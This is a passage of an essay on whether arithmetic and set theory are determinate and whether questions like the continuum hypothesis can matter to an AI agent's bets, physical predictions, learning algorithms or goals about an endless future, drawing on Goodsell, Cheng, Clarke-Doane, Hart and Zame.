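In *Arithmetic is Determinate*, Goodsell (2021) separates two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is whether our sentences about numbers have definite meanings, and the second is whether the facts about numbers are themselves definite. Even a sentence with exactly one meaning could lack a definite truth value if the facts it described were indefinite. Goodsell's proof addresses the second question.

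It relies on a claim about collections, which he illustrates with jazz. At some point in 1955 it might have been indeterminate whether Sonny Rollins or John Coltrane was in Miles Davis's quintet. But if we take five particular people, it can't be indeterminate who is among them. Similarly, it might be indeterminate which things are the whole numbers, but if we take the things that are in fact the numbers, that collection can't gain or lose members.

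Goodsell also assumes that different numbers are determinately different and that the axioms of second-order PA are determinately true. Goodsell then considers the collection of things that are in fact the numbers, in their usual order. Each of them is determinately some number of steps from the first, so the collection determinately satisfies the axioms. By Dedekind's theorem, any other structure that satisfies the axioms is a copy of this one. So whatever the numbers turn out to be, they have this structure. The truth of an arithmetical sentence depends only on the structure, so every such sentence is determinately true or determinately false.

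Someone who doubts that "finite" is determinate can object to the second-order axioms, since induction for any collection of numbers rules out nonstandard numbers from the start. Goodsell replies that those who question the determinacy of arithmetic have shown little interest in denying its basic axioms. That is a fair reply to people who accept induction in this strong form, but it won't persuade those, like Warren and Waxman, who ask what in our practice justifies it.

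The proof does not extend from numbers to sets. Goodsell reports that his basic logic isn't enough to make set theory determinate, even assuming that the second-order axioms of ZFC are determinately true and that sets have their members determinately. This is probably because counting from 0 reaches every number in finitely many steps, but there is no comparable way to reach every subset of an infinite set. A particular collection of real numbers can't gain members, but it may still be indeterminate whether it contains all the real numbers.

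### Cheng's grades of justification

In *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, Cheng (2026) sets aside whether an independent question has a determinate answer and asks how well we can justify an answer to it. If PA leaves a sentence undecided, we can add either the sentence or its negation to PA. Cheng argues that our reasons for preferring one addition depend on how much set theory it takes to prove the sentence, and calls this view graded non-pluralism.

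The case for Con(PA) is strong. ZFC proves it, and anyone who thinks about why they accept PA seems committed to believing PA consistent. PA plus the denial of Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency. It is also no stronger than PA, because one can translate all its theorems into theorems of PA, which is impossible for PA plus Con(PA). Adding Con(PA) is the natural first step towards the stronger theories that mathematicians use, which can be ranked in a single order of strength.

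Not all of these reasons help an agent decide how to bet. Strength makes a theory more useful, but a stronger theory also makes more claims that could be false. Cheng concedes that calling the denial of Con(PA) false assumes the standard numbers, so a radical pluralist need not accept that it is false. Only the reasons that support PA's consistency bear directly on whether a machine will halt. Cheng thinks that similar criteria apply to ZFC. An agent can't rely on ZFC to prove Con(ZFC), but the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal does imply it.

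Friedman has looked for decades for natural statements about finite objects that ZFC can't prove. In 1998 he published some that imply the consistency of ZFC with a subtle cardinal, one of the smaller large cardinals. In 2025 he announced a universal checkable sentence that is equivalent, given only weak arithmetic, to the consistency of a system with somewhat stronger large cardinal axioms. Other statements of his reach the level of huge cardinals, which are much larger. Feferman and others have questioned whether such statements arise naturally in mathematics, since Friedman designed them to be unprovable in ZFC.

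Cheng concludes that we can't settle such questions from the clarity of our conception of the whole numbers alone. There are decisive reasons to accept arithmetical sentences that ZFC proves, and strong reasons to accept those whose proofs need only small large cardinals. For those that need very large cardinals, there is currently no decisive reason to choose either side, so Cheng recommends suspending judgement. This differs from pluralism because future work may supply a decisive reason.

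Someone who believes arithmetic is determinate can accept all this, since a definite question can still be hard to answer. For universal checkable sentences, Cheng's view also makes the agent's task look harder than it is. To bet on Friedman's 2025 sentence, an agent only has to believe that the large cardinal axioms are consistent, not that the large cardinals exist. Even someone who thinks there are no infinite sets can believe the axioms are consistent.

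The agent can then express these grades as credences. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine from February 2026 that searches for a contradiction in ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals. If that theory is consistent, so is ZFC, so an agent's credence in its consistency can't exceed its credence in Con(ZFC). Suppose the agent gives 0.91 to ZFC, 0.88 to ZFC with subtle cardinals and 0.7 to ZFC with a huge cardinal. It should stake its 40 units in all three cases, since staking has an expected value of 91, 88 and 70 units respectively. The agent has good reason to lower its credence as the cardinals grow, since Kenneth Kunen proved that an even stronger axiom, that Reinhardt cardinals exist, contradicts the axiom of choice.

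### Betting on Con(ZFC) and betting on CH

If forcing connects the universes that pluralists about sets accept, Con(ZFC) has the same truth value in all of them, because forcing adds no whole numbers. An agent can then bet on Con(ZFC) without choosing among these universes, whereas for CH it would need weights for them or a purpose that favours one. Con(ZFC) is true in some universes and false in others only in a wider multiverse that includes universes with nonstandard numbers.

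An agent that takes that wider multiverse seriously, or suspects that "finite" is indeterminate for some other reason, could treat Con(ZFC) as true on some sharpenings and false on others. Caprice, the rule that permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening, would then let it stake 40 units on the machine halting, even for a prize of 41. None of the writers on arithmetic discusses this choice, but it is a bad one. The agent would lose its 40 units unless a physical machine halted, and the record of set theory gives it good reason to expect that this won't happen. Its doubts about the meaning of "finite" don't weaken that evidence. With CH, no machine's behaviour could show that the same choice was a bad one.

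A designer also has more freedom with CH than with Con(ZFC). If a set theory in which CH holds suits an AI system's purpose, the designer can add CH to its axioms without changing what it proves about whole numbers, and so without changing its predictions about any Turing machine. Adding the denial of Con(ZFC) would make the system predict that the 215-state machine halts. If ZFC is consistent, that prediction is wrong, although running the machine for any finite time would not refute it.

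## Whether any real outcome can depend on set theory

If the continuum hypothesis (CH) can't affect anything that happens, an agent never needs a credence in CH to predict the results of its actions. In *Floating in Platonic heaven*, Aaronson points out that a physical process could easily depend on Goldbach's conjecture, since a program could search for a counterexample and halt if it found one. He asks whether anyone can imagine such a process for CH. Set theory could also affect a decision through the model an agent plans with, or through its goal.

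### Why no computer's behaviour turns on CH

A statement is absolute between two models of set theory if it has the same truth value in both. Arithmetical sentences are absolute between any two models that have the same whole numbers. Gödel's constructible universe, built inside a model, has the same whole numbers as that model, and forcing adds no new ones. From any model of ZFC we can therefore build one where CH is true and another where it is false, without changing the truth value of any arithmetical sentence.

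Adding CH to ZFC doesn't prove anything new about whole numbers. Suppose ZFC and CH together prove some arithmetical sentence. Both hold in the constructible universe of every model of ZFC, so the sentence holds there too. The surrounding model has the same whole numbers, so the sentence is also true in that model. The sentence is therefore true in every model of ZFC, so ZFC proves it without CH. A similar argument with forcing shows that adding the negation of CH doesn't prove anything new about whole numbers either.

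Whether a program halts is an arithmetical question, so no run of any computer depends on CH. Even an infinitely fast computer that checked every whole number in two minutes would reveal only arithmetical facts. The same is true of computers that nobody runs, which matters because an agent has to consider acts it won't perform. Clarke-Doane argues that without objective facts about consistency, there would be no fact about what an unused computer would do if someone set it to search for a contradiction in PA. Doubts about CH alone don't create this problem.

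Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1961 that a wider class of sentences is absolute. These sentences begin "there is a real number x such that for every real number y" or "for every real number x there is a real number y", and otherwise quantify only over whole numbers. Each has the same truth value in a universe of sets, in its constructible universe and in its forcing extensions.

Shoenfield's theorem covers some strong safety guarantees. Suppose a reactor runs in discrete steps, and a computer can check whether it is safe at each step. One real number can encode how a controller would respond to every possible history, and another can encode an endless sequence of disturbances. The claim that some controller keeps the reactor safe at every step, whatever the disturbances, has the form the theorem requires. Its truth therefore doesn't depend on CH, even if we allow controllers that no computer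 could run.

CH is about sets of real numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The negation of CH has some consequences for real numbers that fall outside Shoenfield's class. For example, it implies that some real number lies outside the constructible universe, which contains at most ℵ₁ real numbers. But nobody could observe this, because any finite string of digits is also the beginning of a constructible number.

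Some set theory is relevant to computers despite absoluteness, since large cardinal axioms imply that a machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC will run forever. In comments published by the science journalist John Horgan, Aaronson takes it for granted that every Turing machine either halts or runs forever, whatever anyone's axioms can prove, but he doesn't take the same view of statements in set theory. He can hold both positions, at least for CH, because absoluteness means that no fact about a machine would settle CH.

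If a bookmaker settles bets by running a program, an agent should therefore ignore CH when it estimates its chance of being paid. The agent could treat CH as evidence about an undecided machine without violating the laws of probability, but these theorems give it no reason to.

### Single states and whole sets of states

Physicists usually assume that disputes over the axioms of set theory make no difference to physics. Clarke-Doane calls this the insularity thesis and argues against it in *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, which he revised in July 2026. He compares V = L with large cardinal axioms strong enough to imply Projective Determinacy. His main results don't depend on CH, which can be true or false alongside those large cardinals.

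His argument depends on the difference between one state of a system and a set of states. Shoenfield's theorem can guarantee that a given state has some property whichever axioms we use. But physicists often want to say that almost every state has the property, which makes sense only if the set of states with the property has a probability. The axioms can affect whether that set has a probability even when they don't affect which states are in it.

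Suppose a bookmaker draws two random real numbers and pays if the first comes before the second in the standard ordering of the constructible universe. If V = L, the winning pairs form a non-measurable set like the one in Freiling's dart argument, so winning has no defined probability. If the large cardinals exist, only countably many real numbers are constructible, so both numbers almost certainly fall outside the ordering and the chance of winning is 0.

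An agent that accepts the large cardinals should refuse to stake 40 units on this event, while an agent that accepts V = L can't calculate an expected utility. But neither agent will ever face this bet, because the bookmaker can't settle it. However many digits of the two numbers someone reads, whether the event occurred still depends on the remaining digits.

Clarke-Doane's simplest examples make the law governing an imaginary system depend on a set-theoretic question. In one, a system settles where its energy z⁴ − γz² is lowest. He sets γ to −1 if every set of real numbers on a certain list is measurable, and to +1 otherwise. If the large cardinals exist, the system settles at z = 0. If V = L, it settles at either z = 1/√2 or z = −1/√2. He doesn't claim that any real material behaves this way. An engineer working with such a system would measure γ and wouldn't need to know why it had that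 value.

### A magnet and a black hole

Clarke-Doane's more important results concern models that physicists already use. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each pointing up or down. Clarke-Doane takes an infinite three-dimensional grid and pairs each spin with one neighbour, so that only partners affect each other. At absolute zero, each spin copies its partner. If the partners already match, no spin ever changes, so each pair can store one bit forever.

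He labels pairs with finite sequences of whole numbers and uses the spins to describe a tree, which is a set of sequences that also contains every initial segment of each of its members. A pair points down if its sequence belongs to the tree and up if it doesn't. An observer follows a path by reading the spins of pairs whose sequences each extend the last. If the tree has an infinite branch, an observer who follows that branch reads "down" forever. If it has none, every path eventually leaves the tree, and the observer reads only "up" from then on.

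Now suppose an infinite code partly describes the grid and a second code fills in the rest. For some first codes, there is a second code that makes every path end in an unbroken run of "up" readings. Clarke-Doane proves that if the large cardinals exist, the set of these first codes has a probability under every distribution. If V = L, the set has no probability under at least one distribution.

His other theorem concerns the Kerr solution of Einstein's equations, which describes a rotating black hole. The black hole contains a boundary beyond which the earlier state of the universe no longer determines what happens. Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk proved, for a class of such black holes, that spacetime can continue across part of this boundary with distances and times varying continuously. Clarke-Doane considers small variations of one such continuation within a thin layer. He groups variations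 that are identical close enough to the boundary and asks for a rule that picks one variation from each group.

To show how hard this is, he places an infinite series of tiny bumps closer and closer to the boundary. Each bump can be present or absent, so each arrangement corresponds to an infinite sequence of bits. Two arrangements belong to the same group exactly when their sequences differ in only finitely many places. These are the same groups as in the infinite hat-guessing game.

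Suppose a measurable rule picked the representatives, and we chose the bits by tossing coins. Changing finitely many bits wouldn't change the rule's choice, so a theorem called a zero-one law implies that the rule would almost certainly choose one particular representative. But each group contains only countably many sequences, so the chance that the tosses produce a sequence in that representative's group is 0. ZFC therefore proves that no measurable rule exists. V = L implies that a non-measurable rule can be defined using only real numbers and whole numbers, while Projective Determinacy implies that no rule can be defined this way.

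Clarke-Doane acknowledges limits to both theorems. The magnet works as an infinite memory, and the result doesn't explain how real magnets become magnetised. He also hasn't shown that a single way of preparing the magnet would leave all the required microscopic states possible. The black hole rule chooses between descriptions that already agree near the boundary, not between different futures. Its continuations don't have to obey Einstein's equations beyond the boundary, and he counts two descriptions as different even if they differ only in their coordinates.

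Every finite part of the magnet is also free of the problem. For the infinite magnet, the theorem implies that some distribution causes trouble if V = L, but it needn't be the distribution used in physics. Clarke-Doane says nobody has yet shown that the regularity of a natural property depends on these axioms for a physically distinguished model and measure.

An older example involves CH more directly. Itamar Pitowsky used CH to construct a model that gives a particle's spin a definite value in every direction, using a function too irregular for ordinary probability theory. Farah and Magidor (2012) proved in *Independence of the existence of Pitowsky spin models* that ZFC alone doesn't guarantee that such a function exists. They think their result probably has no physical interpretation, but that it lends some weight to choosing between set theories by their scientific consequences. Clarke-Doane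 notes that the result doesn't show that quantum experiments would have different results in different universes of sets.

### What a finite agent should make of this

One could object to Clarke-Doane that physicists only ever use countably many procedures and approximate results. He replies that determinism concerns the world itself, so the limits of our descriptions and measurements don't matter. This reasonably defends a thesis about determinism, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to bet. The agent's choice can depend only on its own program and finitely many readings.

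Clarke-Doane suggests that infinite idealisations might have practical effects. If simulations keep giving different results as programmers refine the grid or change the method, the theory may lack the stability that physicists assumed. But he concedes that such a failure wouldn't directly distinguish between V = L and Projective Determinacy, and that set theory usually isn't the first explanation to consider. An agent whose forecasts change with every refinement should look for a missing physical assumption or a bad approximation. If the forecasts stabilise, it can act on them without choosing between the axioms.

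Nobody knows the final laws of physics, so the agent may want to allow a small chance that some outcome does depend on CH. Suppose it gives this a credence of 0.01 and must choose between two designs. They perform equally well if physics doesn't depend on CH. If it does, the first design yields an extra 100 units when CH is true, and the second yields them when CH is false. With a credence of 0.6 in CH, the first design has an expected extra value of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 units. Knowing whether CH is true would raise this to 1 unit, so the agent should give up at most 0.4 units to find out. If it were certain of the dependence, the answer would be worth 40 units.

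### A learner that nobody can run

The learning problem Ben-David and colleagues discovered seems to connect CH with something an engineer might want. A website owner has to choose an advertisement that will interest most visitors but doesn't know who will visit. In the idealised version, each visitor is a real number, and ZFC with CH proves that a successful learner exists, but ZFC alone doesn't prove this.

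"Exists" here means only that there is some function from samples to finite sets. Ben-David and colleagues themselves traced the problem to this definition, which doesn't require an algorithm. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proves that no successful learner is Borel measurable, which means roughly that one can't build it from continuous functions in countably many steps. This is a theorem of ZFC, so it holds whether or not CH is true. Hart thinks the original paper should have said that this kind of learning is impossible.

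The version of the game in which Alice leaves out just one of her points shows why. Suppose she has three real numbers and sends Bob two of them, and suppose her choice depends continuously on the numbers. If she leaves out the largest, she must also leave out the largest after any sufficiently small change. One can move continuously from any three distinct numbers to any other three without changing their order, so she always leaves out the largest. The missing number could then be anything above the two Bob receives, and his finite set can't contain all these possibilities. Hart shows that a Borel measurable strategy fails for much the same reason, since it is continuous on a very large set of triples.

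Hart traces the link between CH and such finite patterns to Kazimierz Kuratowski, who proved in 1951 that a set has at most ℵ₁ members exactly when one can divide its ordered triples into three collections, each finite in one direction. "Finite in the first direction" means that once we fix the second and third members of a triple, only finitely many first members put it in that collection. For whole numbers, it is enough to divide ordered pairs into two collections, those whose first member is at most the second and all the others. For real numbers, three collections of triples are enough exactly when CH holds.

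An agent could make a bad investment by confusing the existence of a function with the existence of a program. Suppose it can invest 40 units in building the learner and will receive 100 if the finished program works. Any program it built would have to work with finitely many digits at a time, so it would be Borel measurable and would fail whether CH is true or false. The investment is therefore worth nothing. But an agent with a credence of 0.6 in CH is at least 60% confident that a successful learner exists as a function, and if it mistook this for the probability that its program would work, it might value the investment at 60 units or more.

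The agent should change the model instead. Hart points out that the original problem makes no essential use of the structure of the real numbers, and that the visitors could just as well be labelled with fractions. Fractions, like finite strings, can be listed in a sequence, so CH no longer matters. Hart leaves open whether this change would produce a useful learner.

If the labels are 64-bit numbers, the problem as stated becomes trivial, because the learner can name all 2⁶⁴ of them. The idealised goal therefore leaves out something the website owner cares about, such as the cost of reaching a large audience. Once the owner limits the size of the audience, only finitely many learners are possible for each sample size. A program could in principle determine whether any of them is good enough by solving polynomial inequalities.

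Similar problems can arise when an agent needs a policy for a family of situations. Clarke-Doane cites a recent result by Levy about families of games. Each game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. But ZFC doesn't settle whether one can always measurably choose an equilibrium for every game in such a family, even if one player's gain is always the other's loss. An agent that can distinguish only finitely many games can list an equilibrium for each. If small errors in identifying the game would have serious consequences, the agent needs more precise measurements, which no new axiom can provide.

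### Goals about an endless future

A goal can cause trouble even if nothing in the agent's environment does. Suppose designers want an AI system to care equally about every generation in an endless future. A welfare stream lists how well off each generation is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers want a complete ranking of these streams that meets two conditions. Swapping the welfare of any two generations should make no difference, and a stream in which every generation is better off should rank higher. (Some versions require only that one generation is better off and none worse off.)

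Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, but his proof uses the axiom of choice. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that the axiom can't be avoided. No such ranking is measurable, and in Solovay's model, where every set of real numbers is measurable, no such ranking exists. Their existence is therefore independent of ZF with dependent choice.

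Zame's proof supposes that a ranking is measurable and that someone draws two streams at random. Reordering finitely many generations doesn't affect which stream ranks higher, so by a zero-one law, the chance that the first ranks higher is 0 or 1. The second has the same chance, so both chances are 0 and the streams almost certainly tie. Some stream must then tie with almost all the others. But we can take more than half of all streams, measured by probability, and raise every generation's welfare so slightly that the raised streams also make up more than half. The streams that tied before now rank higher than the stream they tied with, so the tied streams and their raised versions don't overlap. Each set has a probability above one half, which is impossible.

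Zame also claimed that any ranking of this kind, measurable or not, must tie almost all pairs in a certain technical sense. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, due to appear in the same journal, gives a counterexample in which almost no pairs tie. It confirms that Zame's other theorems are correct.

Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Even if each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1, and a ranking is required to favor an improvement only when infinitely many generations gain, any ranking that satisfies these conditions is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) adds that proving complete rankings exist requires a stronger form of the axiom of choice than proving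 non-measurable sets exist.

Such a ranking has to compare streams like the following two. In stream A, the generations' welfare is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on. Stream B is the same with the 1s and 0s swapped.

| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total for B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

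Stream A has the higher total after 1, 5, 9, … generations, stream B has the higher total after 3, 7, 11, … and they are level after every even number of generations. Lauwers completes the ranking with a free ultrafilter, a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers, which are called "large". For any set of whole numbers, either the set or its complement is large, but not both, and the overlap of two large sets is always large. One stream ranks at least as high as another if its total is at least as high after a large set of numbers of generations. Exactly one of the three sets in the example is large, so whether A wins, B wins or they tie depends on the ultrafilter. Nobody can describe a free ultrafilter explicitly, so a designer can't program this rule.

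A designer could write a formula instead. If V = L, there is a definable ordering of all sets, and the formula could pick the first suitable ranking in that ordering. But Zame proved that no definable ranking can be proved in ZFC to meet the conditions. Whether the AI system's goal makes sense would then depend on an independent statement.

The system doesn't need to bet that V = L and try to follow the formula, because it can only consider streams that it can describe, such as those a program could list, and there are only countably many of these. It can rank them completely without the axiom of choice by going through the pairs in a fixed order and settling each pair that the conditions and earlier decisions leave open. The disadvantage is that the order of the pairs determines the result in cases like A and B, much as a choice of notation determined the probability of CH.

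If the ranking must also respond when just one generation gains, no program can apply it to every pair. For example, a stream could have a 1 at generation n if a given Turing machine halts at step n, and a 0 everywhere else. This stream ranks above a stream of zeros exactly when the machine halts, which no program can determine for every machine. The system would still face difficult questions about whether machines halt, without having to settle any about sets.

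Changing the goal is therefore better than betting on V = L, but the decision belongs to the designers, because a different ranking may express different values. They could give later generations less weight, though Frank Ramsey thought this came "merely from the weakness of the imagination". A less controversial reason for giving the distant future less weight is that it may never come. If each generation has a 1% chance of being the last, generation n exists with probability 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected total welfare is finite. Stream A's expected total is then about 0.005 higher than B's. But if the system gives any positive credence to a future that is certain to go on forever, the problem returns for that possibility.

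The designers could also accept an incomplete ranking. Zame describes one called the overtaking criterion, under which a stream is better if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. This rule is explicit and treats all generations equally, but it doesn't rank A against B. The system may then choose either, which can lead to a bad sequence of choices. Suppose it starts with A+, a version of A in which the second generation's welfare is 1 instead of 0. The running total of A+ is never behind that of B, but the two are level after 3, 7, 11, … generations, so the criterion doesn't rank them either. The system could swap A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves the second generation worse off and nobody better off. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans before it makes the first swap.
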